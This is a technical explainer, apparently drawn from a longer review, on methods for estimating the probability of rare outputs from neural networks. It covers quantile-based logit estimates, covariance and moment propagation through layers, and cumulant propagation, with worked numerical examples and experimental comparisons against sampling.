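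The shortest accepting vector, u*, is an odd choice for d if we take the three Gaussian cases literally. When only one rival matters, u* is perpendicular to that rival's boundary. If d is u*, the remainder then has no effect on whether the target wins, and QLD does no better than plain sampling. In the equal-weight case above, for example, u* points along the diagonal. Using it as d would replace a and b with new parts, and the first part alone would determine whether the target wins. With a single rival and Gaussian activations, the best d would be at 45 degrees to u*.

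QLD can therefore gain from this direction only when several rivals matter. The last section's proof shows how. Every accepted vector reaches at least β along u*, where β is the length of u*, so a pair can only be accepted if a_i is at least β. QLD's estimate is thus the product of two shares:

- the share of samples that reach at least β along d, and
- the average share of remainders that are accepted with one of those values of a.

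Suppose 20 of the 65,536 samples reach far enough, and on average one remainder in a thousand is accepted with them. The estimate is 20/65,536 × 1/1,000, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. If the two parts are independent, the expected number of accepted samples among the original 65,536 is only 0.02, so plain sampling would almost certainly return zero. Recombining can still give an estimate because each of the two shares is large enough to measure from the sample. In the example worked by hand, β was 1.5. One of the five samples reached it, and two of the five remainders were accepted with that sample, so the estimate was 1/5 × 2/5, or 8%.

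The first share replaces the Φ(−β) used with the fitted Gaussian. QLD counts the activations beyond the plane through u* instead of assuming a Gaussian tail there. The second share then corrects for the rivals that the plane leaves out. But if no sampled activation reaches β, the estimate is zero, no matter how many pairs there are.

Wu tried to avoid estimates of zero by modelling one of the two parts as a Gaussian with the sample's mean and covariance. This can give a positive estimate even when all n² combinations are far from the acceptance region, but in his experiments it did worse than ordinary QLD.

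Wu also points out that the method can use more than two parts. Cutting the whitened space into k perpendicular subspaces would give nᵏ combinations, so three parts would turn 65,536 samples into about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ synthetic activations. But each extra cut adds an independence assumption, and counting takes more computation. The sorting method works because one part is a single number. With two larger subspaces, the count would take on the order of n² steps. Wu chose the split into 1 and 511 dimensions for this reason and left other splits for future work.

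### The error in the public code

The routine that looks for u* starts at the origin. At each step it picks a random rival whose inequality the current vector violates and projects the vector onto that rival's half-space. Whenever the vector satisfies every inequality, to within a small tolerance, the routine multiplies it by 0.99 to shorten it and continues. After 200 steps it returns the next accepting vector it reaches. This vector may be slightly too long, but that doesn't matter because QLD uses only its direction.

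The sign error described in the last section made the tolerance test count a vector exactly on a boundary as a violation. Every projection puts the vector exactly on a boundary, so the test would still report a condition as broken right after the routine had fixed it.

After running their experiments, Wu and Hilton had themselves noticed minor bugs in how their code handled the tolerance, but they did not expect the bugs to have affected the results. Parulekar and Liu, who use the corrected code in all their comparisons, report that the correction improved QLD's results. The numbers published in 2024 therefore make the method look worse than it is.

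The correction changes only the direction d. If a and b were independent, a poor choice of d would make QLD's estimates noisier but leave them right on average. With real activations, d also determines which dependencies the recombination breaks, so a better d may have reduced bias as well as noise.

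## How are means and covariances carried through the layers of a network?

GLD and QLD fit a distribution only to the model's final output. Moment propagation instead calculates the mean and covariance of each layer from those of the previous layer. When a step needs information that a mean and covariance don't contain, the method makes a default assumption, and the quality of the estimate depends on that assumption.

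### The presumption of independence

If we know the averages E[X] and E[Y] of two quantities but nothing about how X and Y are related, the simplest default is to guess that E[XY] equals E[X]E[Y]. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this guess the presumption of independence. Their 2022 paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, treats it as a general way of reasoning about quantities that nobody can calculate exactly.

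Their main example comes from number theory. A random whole number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we estimate the probability of both as 1/(ln N)². We should revise this estimate when we notice a connection between the two. For instance, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same method fails completely for x and x + 1, because one of them is always even.

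Christiano and his co-authors define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It must return a guess even when the arguments are poor, whereas a proof checker returns nothing until it receives a valid proof. They list six properties a good estimator should have and know of no estimator with all six. They also expect that a valid argument will sometimes make an estimate worse.

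This kind of reasoning differs from sampling. Wu describes a circuit that maps n bits to 0 or 1, with 100 of its outputs already known. If n is 20 and all 100 outputs are 1, a sampler would estimate the average output as 1. A heuristic estimator uses the 100 known values and assigns ½ to each of the million or so others, so its estimate is 0.50005. The estimate changes further only if someone finds a reason in the circuit's structure to expect a different average for the unknown outputs.

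Estimates of rare events often multiply many probabilities as if they were independent, which can make them badly wrong. Wu's thesis gives the example of counting valid Sudoku grids. Treating the 27 constraints (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes) as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids. Satisfying the boxes exactly and treating only the rows and columns as independent raises the estimate to about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

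### From means to covariances

Christiano and colleagues apply the idea to arithmetic circuits, which compute a result by adding and multiplying inputs and constants. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians.

Mean propagation goes through the circuit in order and estimates the mean of each step. For a sum, it adds the means, which is exact. For a product, it multiplies the means, which is the presumption of independence. If z is an input with mean 0 and variance 1, this estimates the mean of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, although the true mean is 1.

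Covariance propagation also keeps the variance of every intermediate quantity and the covariance of every pair. Write μ_i for the mean of x_i and σ_ij for the covariance of x_i and x_j, so that σ_ii is a variance. The product x_k = x_i x_j has mean μ_i μ_j + σ_ij, again exactly. But its covariance with a third quantity x_l depends on how all three vary together. The method assumes that they are jointly Gaussian, which gives

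σ_kl = μ_i σ_jl + μ_j σ_il.

The same assumption gives the variance of the product:

σ_kk = σ_ii σ_jj + σ_ij² + μ_i² σ_jj + μ_j² σ_ii + 2 μ_i μ_j σ_ij.

One reason to choose a Gaussian is that it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the least information beyond them. Another is that when the true distribution isn't Gaussian, we often don't know how it differs from one.

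For the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), mean propagation multiplies the means of the two factors and gives 0 × 1 = 0. Covariance propagation also adds their covariance, which is 1 because both factors contain z₂, and gives the correct mean of 1.

The Gaussian assumption starts to fail under repeated multiplication. For a standard Gaussian z, the formulas correctly give z² a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. They also give z⁴, the product of z² with itself, the correct mean of 1 + 2 = 3. But the variance formula treats z² as Gaussian, so it gives z⁴ a variance of 16 when the true variance is 96.

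Keeping every covariance takes on the order of n² steps for a circuit with n operations. A faster version tracks only selected pairs and treats the other covariances as zero, but this can produce negative variances, which are impossible. Suppose X, Y and Z each have variance 1, X and Y have covariance 0.9, and so do Y and Z. If we treat the covariance of X and Z as zero, the calculated variance of X − 2Y + Z is −1.2. If we instead set that covariance to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the value that adds the least information beyond the known covariances, the variance is 0.42.

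### One layer of a neural network

A layer of a multilayer perceptron first computes y = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. It then applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of y. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

The first step needs no assumption. If x has mean μ and covariance Σ, then y has

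mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ,

whatever the distribution of x. ReLU is harder, because its average output depends on the whole distribution of its input. The usual assumption is that y is Gaussian. Each coordinate of y is a weighted sum of many numbers, and the central limit theorem says that such sums tend towards a Gaussian under suitable conditions. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, describe this justification as a loose one.

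Take one coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let α = μ/σ. Write φ for the height of the standard Gaussian curve and Φ, as before, for the probability below a point. After ReLU, the coordinate has

mean μΦ(α) + σφ(α),

and the average of its square is

(μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α).

Subtracting the square of the mean from the second expression gives the variance. For example, a coordinate with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 has mean 0.083 and standard deviation 0.26 after ReLU. Both formulas are exact if the input is Gaussian.

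The next layer also needs the covariance between each pair of outputs. Wright and his co-authors derive it as a series. Let m_i be the mean output of unit i as a function of its mean input, and m_i⁽ᵏ⁾ its k-th derivative. If the inputs to units i and j have correlation ρ, their outputs have covariance

Σ (ρᵏ/k!) · σ_iᵏ m_i⁽ᵏ⁾ · σ_jᵏ m_j⁽ᵏ⁾, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

For ReLU, the first two terms are

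Φ(α_i)Φ(α_j)σ_ij + ½ρ²σ_iσ_jφ(α_i)φ(α_j).

In the first term, Φ(α_i) is the probability that unit i's input is positive, so the term multiplies the covariance of the two units' inputs by each unit's probability of being active.

Wright and his co-authors compared the series with numerical integration for two inputs with standard deviation 1, correlation 0.5, and means between −5 and 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four, compared with 0.116 for an earlier approximation.

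Wu gives two other ways to obtain the covariance. The one he prefers is to integrate numerically over the two inputs. The other is to apply ReLU to one coordinate at a time and replace the result with a Gaussian after each step. This needs only the covariance between a coordinate that has gone through ReLU and one that hasn't, which is Φ(α_i)σ_ij. Applying this formula to each coordinate in turn gives Φ(α_i)Φ(α_j)σ_ij, so this method keeps only the first term of the series.

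The first term is often enough in wide networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues note that the covariance between two different units in such a network typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the width n grows. For units with mean zero and correlation 1/16, the second term is 2% of the first. But each unit has a correlation of 1 with itself, so their method computes the variances exactly.

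### Computing forward and projecting back

Even if the inputs to a ReLU layer are Gaussian, the outputs are not, because each unit is exactly zero on some share of inputs and never negative. Covariance propagation approximates the outputs with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance, and passes that Gaussian to the next layer.

Wu calls an estimate of this type a deduction-projection estimate (DPE). It alternates between two kinds of step. A deduction step calculates exactly what a layer does to the current distribution. A projection step replaces the result with a member of a simpler family, which keeps the next calculation manageable but introduces all of the estimate's error.

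Alignment Research Center describes the same cycle as layer-by-layer activation modelling. This requires a family of distributions for each layer and a rule for choosing a distribution from the next layer's family based on the current layer's distribution. If the last layer outputs 1 when the rare event happens and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the probability that the final distribution assigns to 1. If the distributions are Gaussian and Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the fit, the rule is to match the mean and covariance, which is covariance propagation.

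Plain sampling also fits this description, with finite lists of activations as the family. A layer maps one list to another, so no projection is needed and the result is exact for the inputs on the list. But the estimate is zero unless one of those inputs produces the event.

Wu describes GLD and QLD as based on simplified DPEs. Both methods approximate only once, at the end, while covariance propagation approximates at every nonlinear layer. In a language model, covariance propagation would produce a mean and covariance for the pre-unembedding activation. The acceptance region calculation for a fitted Gaussian would then work unchanged.

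Wright and colleagues showed that calculated means and variances can stay accurate through many such cycles. They fed Gaussian inputs to random networks with four and eight layers and compared the calculated moments with estimates from 75,000 samples. The average ratio of sampled to calculated variance was between 1.007 and 1.016, and the means agreed to within about 0.1% on average. They also trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and added Gaussian noise to individual test images. The average variance ratios for its ten logits were between 1.001 and 1.009. They did not measure tail probabilities in these experiments.

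### Two ReLUs with exact moments and a wrong tail

A very small network is enough to show that accurate moments don't guarantee an accurate tail. Let z be a standard Gaussian and let the network output

y = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

One of the two terms is always zero, and y is simply the distance of z from zero.

Both ReLU inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so α is 0. The formulas give each output a mean of φ(0) = 0.399 and an average square of 0.5, so each has a variance of 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. The product of the two outputs is always zero, which makes their covariance 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. Adding the outputs then gives y

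mean 0.399 + 0.399 = 0.798,

variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.159 = 0.363,

and a standard deviation of 0.603. All of these are exact.

Suppose the rare event is y > 4. It happens when z is above 4 or below −4, which has probability 2 × Φ(−4) = 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The value 4 is (4 − 0.798)/0.603 = 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, so a Gaussian with the correct mean and standard deviation gives a probability of 5.4 × 10⁻⁸, about 1,200 times too low.

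The table compares this estimate with two cruder ones, in which the Gaussian has the wrong standard deviation:

| Covariance of the two ReLU outputs | Standard deviation of y | Pr(y > 3) | Pr(y > 4) | Pr(y > 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (−0.159) | 0.603 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| First term of the series (−0.25) | 0.426 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻²³ |
| Ignored (0) | 0.826 | 3.8 × 10⁻³ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
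| True distribution of y | 0.603 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Ignoring the covariance gives the best estimates, but only by coincidence. It nearly doubles the Gaussian's variance, and the extra width offsets the Gaussian's thin tail when the threshold is near 4. The same Gaussian overestimates the probability at a threshold of 3 and underestimates it by a factor of about three at 5. The first term of the series gives the worst estimates because the two inputs have a correlation of −1, far from the weak correlations in a wide random network.

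The exact moments fail because folding the negative half of the curve onto the positive half reduces the standard deviation from 1 for z to 0.603 for y, but leaves the extreme values of y as large as those of z. The matching Gaussian, which has the smaller standard deviation, also gives a probability of 9% to negative values of y, which are impossible.

Everything up to the final projection was exact in this example, so we get the right answer if we read the probability from the distribution of z instead of fitting a Gaussian to y. Wu gives the example of a network that outputs ReLU(x − 10) for a standard Gaussian x. He argues that covariance propagation would be better than sampling at estimating the chance that the output exceeds 1. This is true if we use the Gaussian for x − 10 before the ReLU, which gives the true value of 1.9 × 10⁻²⁸. If we first fit a Gaussian to the output, its standard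 deviation is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, and the estimate has more than 10²⁴ zeros after the decimal point. In a deeper network we can skip only the last projection, so errors in the tails of the hidden layers would remain.

### Richer families

One response is to project onto a family of distributions that can represent more shapes. Wu suggests mixtures of Gaussians or sums of independent features. In the second family, an activation is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an independent random strength. Each strength can have its own distribution, such as one that is zero on 99% of inputs.

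Suppose a quantity is the number of active features among 20 independent features, each active on 1% of inputs. The probability that at least five are active is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts it at 2 × 10⁻²⁷. A sum of independent features represents this distribution exactly.

Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, show how to fit such a family without sampling. They model each layer as a sum of independent features plus Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. The features of one layer determine a distribution for the next, and they look for new features that fit it. The usual measure of fit is too hard to calculate, so they minimise an upper bound on it. They can calculate this bound because each step of their network applies a nonlinear function in only one direction, so they only need distributions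 over a few numbers at a time. A computer can store these distributions as a grid of small intervals. The amount of computation rises exponentially with how many numbers must be treated jointly. They describe the method's present applicability as fairly narrow.

Choosing features is also difficult for rare events. Alignment Research Center points out that a feature marking dangerous behaviour might barely improve the fit on typical inputs, so a method that minimises average error could leave it out. It considers finding a better measure of fit a major open question.

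Even with a larger family, working one layer at a time can still give wrong estimates, because each projection also discards how the network computed its activations. Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a complicated function h that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. The first layer passes on x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values match. They always match, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 100%. But if h is too complicated for the model of the first layer to capture, then under that model h(x) is a random bit independent of x, and the estimate is ½. With ten such functions and a final layer that requires all ten to match, the estimate would be 1/1,024.

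Modeling all the layers jointly is one possible remedy, but it has its own problem. If the joint distribution includes only combinations of activations that some input can produce, it corresponds to a distribution over real inputs, and the estimate can be positive only if one of those inputs triggers the event. Suppose a function is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one of N inputs, and nobody can tell which in a reasonable time. A sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2N), but a distribution over real inputs will usually give zero. If the joint distribution also includes impossible combinations, a network that checks its own activations for consistency will appear to fail checks that it always passes. Alignment Research Center concludes that good estimates may have to come from properties such as moments, even when no distribution has those moments.

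### Earlier work on uncertainty in networks

Researchers developed most of these formulas to measure how uncertain a network's predictions are. Wright and colleagues trace the formula for the mean after ReLU to a 1999 paper by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton. Later work used assumed density filtering, which updates a distribution and then projects it back onto a simple family. Each update originally came from a new measurement, but in a neural network it comes from the next layer.

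*Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) applies this technique to network activations, keeping a mean and variance for each unit and treating the units as independent. This corresponds to the row of the two-ReLU example that ignores the covariance. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) gives the rules for a full covariance matrix and uses them to explain a network's decisions. The projection is still needed because nonlinear layers do not turn Gaussians into Gaussians (*A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions*, 2021).

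Bayesian neural networks use the same calculations, but their weights are also random, to represent the uncertainty that remains after training. Wright and his co-authors used their series to train small Bayesian networks on nine datasets and found a modest improvement on average, though not on every dataset. An accurate variance is often enough for such purposes, unlike for tail estimation.

### Attention and layer normalisation

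Means and covariances are harder to carry through a transformer because it contains three kinds of operation that a simple ReLU network lacks. Its perceptron layers don't add to the difficulty, since Wright and his co-authors also give formulas for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that many transformers use.

When each token is random, the exact mean and covariance of the vectors that represent the tokens follow directly from the token probabilities. However, the distribution of these vectors is far from Gaussian. In the benchmark's hexadecimal inputs, the vector for each character can take only 16 values.

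Computing the covariance after a residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output, requires the covariance between that input and output. For a ReLU layer, the rule Φ(α_i)σ_ij gives this covariance.

Layer normalisation is harder to handle because it divides by the standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, which differs from one input to the next. The recentring in LayerNorm is linear, but the rescaling makes every output coordinate depend on all the input coordinates, so formulas for functions that act on each coordinate separately don't apply. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output always lies on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), whereas a Gaussian spreads probability on both sides of that surface, where no activation can be.

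When a layer is wide and its coordinates are independent with equal variance, LayerNorm's divisor can be treated as a constant. *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023) uses this approximation, which works because the average square of many such coordinates hardly varies. With 512 independent Gaussian coordinates, the divisor varies by about 3%. In trained transformers, however, a few coordinates can vary far more than the rest. If five independent coordinates accounted for nearly all the variance, the divisor would vary by roughly 30%. A rare output might also depend on the inputs for which the divisor is unusual.

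Attention lets each position in the text draw on the others. The model computes a score for every pair of positions by multiplying vectors derived from the two activations. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the model uses these weights to average another set of vectors. The circuit rules can handle the products if we assume the activations are Gaussian. Softmax is harder because it takes the exponential of each score and divides by their sum. If a score is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, its exponential has mean 7.4 and standard deviation 54. A Gaussian with those moments would be negative 45% of the time, which is impossible for an exponential.

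Wright and colleagues point out that a softmax at the end of a network is not a major obstacle, because we can stop at the logits, but attention uses a softmax in the middle of every layer. They cite published approximations for the mean and variance of softmax, which could form part of a full method. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson say that their one-direction steps could reproduce any transformer, but that a single layer's attention would take many such steps.

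The size of the covariance matrix is another obstacle. Attention mixes positions, so the method has to track the covariance of every pair of coordinates, including pairs at different positions. An input of 32 tokens with 512 numbers each has 16,384 coordinates, so its covariance matrix has 268 million entries.

Several papers carry variances and covariances through complete transformer blocks. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) gives formulas for LayerNorm, attention and the projection that follows, and *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) also tracks a signal through an entire block. Both analyse networks at initialisation, when their weights are still random, to find out whether signals grow or fade with depth. Their formulas use the variance of the weights instead of the weights themselves, so they describe a typical random network and can't give the probability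 of a token in a particular trained one.

*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) also simplifies attention by assuming that every position receives equal weight. This replaces the softmax with a plain average, which is linear. In a trained model, attention often depends strongly on the input, and a rare output may depend on attention picking out one token.

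None of these papers propagates a specified input distribution through the weights of a trained language model. Wu and Hilton's benchmark does not include such a method either, so it does not directly compare covariance propagation with the methods that fit a distribution to sampled activations.

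## Do higher moments beat sampling, and in which networks?

Covariance propagation keeps only the means and covariances of a layer's activations. Wu and colleagues extend it by also calculating higher cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. In wide, shallow networks with random weights, this gives far more accurate estimates than sampling for the same amount of computation, especially for rare events. The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper, and the method has no accuracy guarantee for trained networks.

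### Cumulants

The first cumulant of a random variable X is its mean and the second is its variance. If the mean is zero, the third cumulant is E[X³], which is positive when the distribution has a longer tail on the right. The fourth is then E[X⁴] − 3(E[X²])², which is usually positive when the tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. A Gaussian's third and higher cumulants are all zero.

Several quantities can also have a joint cumulant, written κ(X, Y, …). For two quantities it is their covariance. The general definition starts from the average of a product. We list every way of dividing the factors into groups, multiply the groups' cumulants together, and add up the results. For three factors this gives

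E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z).

If all three means are zero, only the first term remains, so κ(X, Y, Z) is just E[XYZ].

Cumulants suit neural networks because they follow simple rules in weighted sums. When independent quantities are added, their cumulants add too, and multiplying a quantity by w multiplies its k-th cumulant by wᵏ. Suppose we add 100 independent waiting times, each with an exponential distribution of mean 1. The first four cumulants of one waiting time are 1, 1, 2 and 6, so those of the total are 100, 100, 200 and 600. After we subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which is 10, the third cumulant is 200/10³ = 0.2 and the fourth is 600/10⁴ = 0.06.

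### Correcting a Gaussian estimate

To use these numbers, we need the average of some function f of the total, such as a function that equals 1 when the total is very large and 0 otherwise. A Hermite expansion writes f as a sum of fixed polynomials. The first five are

1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and x⁴ − 6x² + 3.

If Y is a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. This lets us calculate each coefficient separately: f_k is the average of f(Y) times the k-th polynomial. The expansion is then

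f(x) = Σ (f_k/k!) He_k(x), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …,

where He_k is the k-th polynomial. Stopping early gives the best polynomial approximation of that degree, measured by mean squared error under the Gaussian.

Now replace Y with a quantity X that has mean 0 and variance 1 but isn't Gaussian. The polynomials x and x² − 1 still average to zero. The average of x³ − 3x is the third cumulant of X, κ₃, and the average of x⁴ − 6x² + 3 is the fourth, κ₄. Averaging the expansion term by term therefore gives

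E[f(X)] = f₀ + f₃κ₃/6 + f₄κ₄/24 + …

The first term is the Gaussian estimate, and the others correct it. For the event that X exceeds a threshold T, the coefficients are simple and the formula becomes

Pr(X > T) ≈ Φ(−T) + φ(T) [κ₃(T² − 1)/6 + κ₄(T³ − 3T)/24].

The 100 waiting times add up to more than 130 when T exceeds 3. A Gaussian puts the probability of this at 0.00135. The third cumulant adds 0.00118 and the fourth adds 0.00020, for a total of 0.00273. The true probability is 0.00275.

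| Threshold, in standard deviations | Gaussian | With third cumulant | With third and fourth | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 2.53 × 10⁻³ | 2.73 × 10⁻³ | 2.75 × 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

At 6 standard deviations, the corrected estimate is 13 times too low, compared with 146 times for the Gaussian estimate. The correction can also overshoot and produce a negative probability. The same formula gives −1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for the chance that the total falls below 60, which is 4 standard deviations below the mean.

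### One layer at a time

The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K. With K = 2, it is a form of covariance propagation. The network's inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so each input has variance 1 and all other input cumulants are zero.

Multiplying by a weight matrix needs no approximation. If y = Wx, each third cumulant of y is a weighted sum of the third cumulants of x:

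κ(y_i, y_j, y_k) = Σ W_ia W_jb W_kc κ(x_a, x_b, x_c), summed over a, b and c.

Other orders follow the same pattern.

The activation function comes next. The algorithm expands it separately for each unit, around a Gaussian with that unit's own mean and variance. A general formula then gives the cumulants of the outputs as a sum of products of Hermite coefficients and input cumulants. For three different units, the largest terms in the third cumulant of their outputs are

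c_i c_j c_k κ(y_i, y_j, y_k) + d_i c_j c_k σ_ij σ_ik + c_i d_j c_k σ_ij σ_jk + c_i c_j d_k σ_ik σ_jk.

Here σ_ij is the covariance of y_i and y_j, while c and d are a unit's first and second Hermite coefficients, rescaled for its standard deviation. For ReLU, c_i is Φ(α_i), the probability that the unit is active, and d_i is φ(α_i)/σ_i. The first term carries forward any existing third cumulant. The other three create new third cumulants from covariances, so activations become non-Gaussian even if the layer's inputs were exactly Gaussian. These three terms are zero for a linear function, because d = 0.

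The algorithm has to cut this sum off after a few terms. As in covariance propagation, that works only when the units are all different. When a unit appears more than once, the algorithm rewrites the cumulant using powers of the output. For example,

κ(x_i, x_i, x_j) = Cov(x_i², x_j) − 2E[x_i] Cov(x_i, x_j),

where x now stands for the layer's outputs. It then expands the square of the activation function as a function in its own right.

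If K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one number from order K + 1. For K = 3, this is the sum of the fourth cumulants κ(x_i, x_i, x_j, x_j) over all i and j. When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

After the last layer, the algorithm returns its estimate of the mean output. To estimate the probability of a rare event, it uses a threshold as the last activation function, so that the mean output is the probability of the event. With K = 3, that last step makes the same kind of correction as in the waiting-time example.

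### The factorized version

At width 256 there are 16.8 million third cumulants, or 2.8 million if we count each set of three units once. Multiplying the whole table by the weights takes on the order of n⁴ operations for width n, more than any other step.

The factorized version stores the table as a sum of products, each built from three vectors, and multiplies those vectors by the weights instead of writing out the full table. Each layer adds 6n products to the sum. The final estimate is unchanged, but for L hidden layers the number of operations falls from the order of n⁴L to n³L².

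For a network of width 256 with four hidden layers, the two largest terms in the paper's operation counts give a total of about 5.7 × 10¹⁰ operations in the basic version and 1.1 × 10¹⁰ in the factorized one. The saving grows with width. It shrinks with depth because the list of products keeps getting longer, and at width 256 it would disappear at about 27 hidden layers.

### Why a few cumulants are enough

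In the waiting-time example, all 100 terms had the same weight, +1/10. If we gave the weights random signs, each term would contribute +0.002 or −0.002 to the third cumulant. Most of these contributions would cancel, so the third cumulant's typical size would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. Fourth powers are always positive, so the fourth cumulant would stay at 0.06. With n terms and random weights of typical size 1/√n, both cumulants shrink in proportion to 1/n.

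The activations in a network aren't independent, but Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for polynomial activation functions. Before the activation function, the mean square of a cumulant of order r is at most of order n^(1−r). The exceptions are paired cumulants, which have even order and include every unit an even number of times. Their limit is n^(2−r). Ignoring cumulants above order K therefore leaves a mean squared error of order n^(−K), except that for odd K some paired cumulants of order K + 1 are too large to ignore. The algorithm accounts for these with the extra number it tracks for odd K.

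### The two theorems

Both theorems fix the number of hidden layers and let the width n grow. The weights θ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 2/n. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network M_θ and an error tolerance ε, and returns an estimate G(θ, ε). For each output i, the estimate satisfies

E_θ[(G(θ, ε)_i − E_X[M_θ(X)_i])²] = O(ε²),

where X is a random Gaussian input and O(ε²) means at most a constant times ε² as n grows. The tolerance may shrink as the width grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

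Sampling reaches this error with about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, so it takes time of order n²/ε². The first theorem shows that the basic algorithm takes at most this long, up to a constant factor. The second theorem shows that when ε² = O(1/n²), the factorized algorithm takes time O(n/ε²), which is n times faster than sampling.

With K = 3, the mean squared error is of order 1/n³. To match it, sampling needs n³ runs and hence n⁵ operations, while the basic algorithm needs n⁴ operations and the factorized one n³. The theorems guarantee a smaller gap than this because K has to be a whole number. If the tolerance falls between the errors for two values of K, the algorithm must use the higher value.

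The error is an average over random weights, so the algorithm could do badly on some individual networks. The proofs also cover only polynomial activation functions, but the Hermite-based algorithms work with any reasonable function that grows no faster than a polynomial, including ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe the proofs can be extended.

The theorems are of little use for rare events because they bound only the absolute error. If the true probability is 10⁻⁶, an estimate of zero is within 10⁻⁶ of it. Ignoring constants, an error of 10⁻⁷ at width 256 would require K = 6, but the experiments stop at K = 4.

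### Estimating average outputs

The main experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. For each network, Wu and colleagues took about 17 billion samples to find the true average output, and compared each method's error with the number of arithmetic operations it used.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling. With four hidden layers, they did 10 to 100 times better. With eight, they did better than sampling for small K but worse at K = 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

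The error fell with width roughly as 1/nᴷ, as the theory predicts. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse. Networks using GELU or tanh, both smooth activation functions, gave similar results.

These comparisons count operations rather than time, and the counts assume an efficient implementation that doesn't exist yet. On actual hardware, the algorithms still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers, but Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they are often slower than sampling for the same accuracy.

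Depth is the more basic problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by 8 for K = 3 and by 16 for K = 4, while sampling error would stay the same. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a follow-up contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes for its later rounds. The blogger jamesrahenry says the contest's networks have 32 layers of 256 units. If the conjecture holds at that depth, the K = 3 error would be about 500 times larger than with four layers.

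### Estimating rare events

For rare events, Wu and colleagues used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The probability of exceeding 3 varied because random weights give different units different means and spreads. They used 205 random seeds and sorted the results into seven groups by true probability, with each group spanning a factor of ten.

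The factorized algorithm with K = 3 used about as many operations as 5,695 sampled inputs. With that many samples, an event with probability 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, occurs once on average. The algorithm's relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

At that probability, 5,695 samples contain 0.01 hits on average, and plain sampling has a relative error of about 1,000%. Reducing the error to 30% would take about 6.3 million samples, or 1,100 times as many. The algorithm still outperformed every other method in the comparison until the probability fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695.

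The comparison included four simpler methods. Below 1/5,695, the ranking was:

1. Cumulant propagation.
2. Sampling to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of each input to the threshold function, followed by the Hermite correction.
3. Sampling to estimate only the mean and variance, followed by a Gaussian tail. This is close to Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD).
4. Always answering zero.
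5. Plain sampling.

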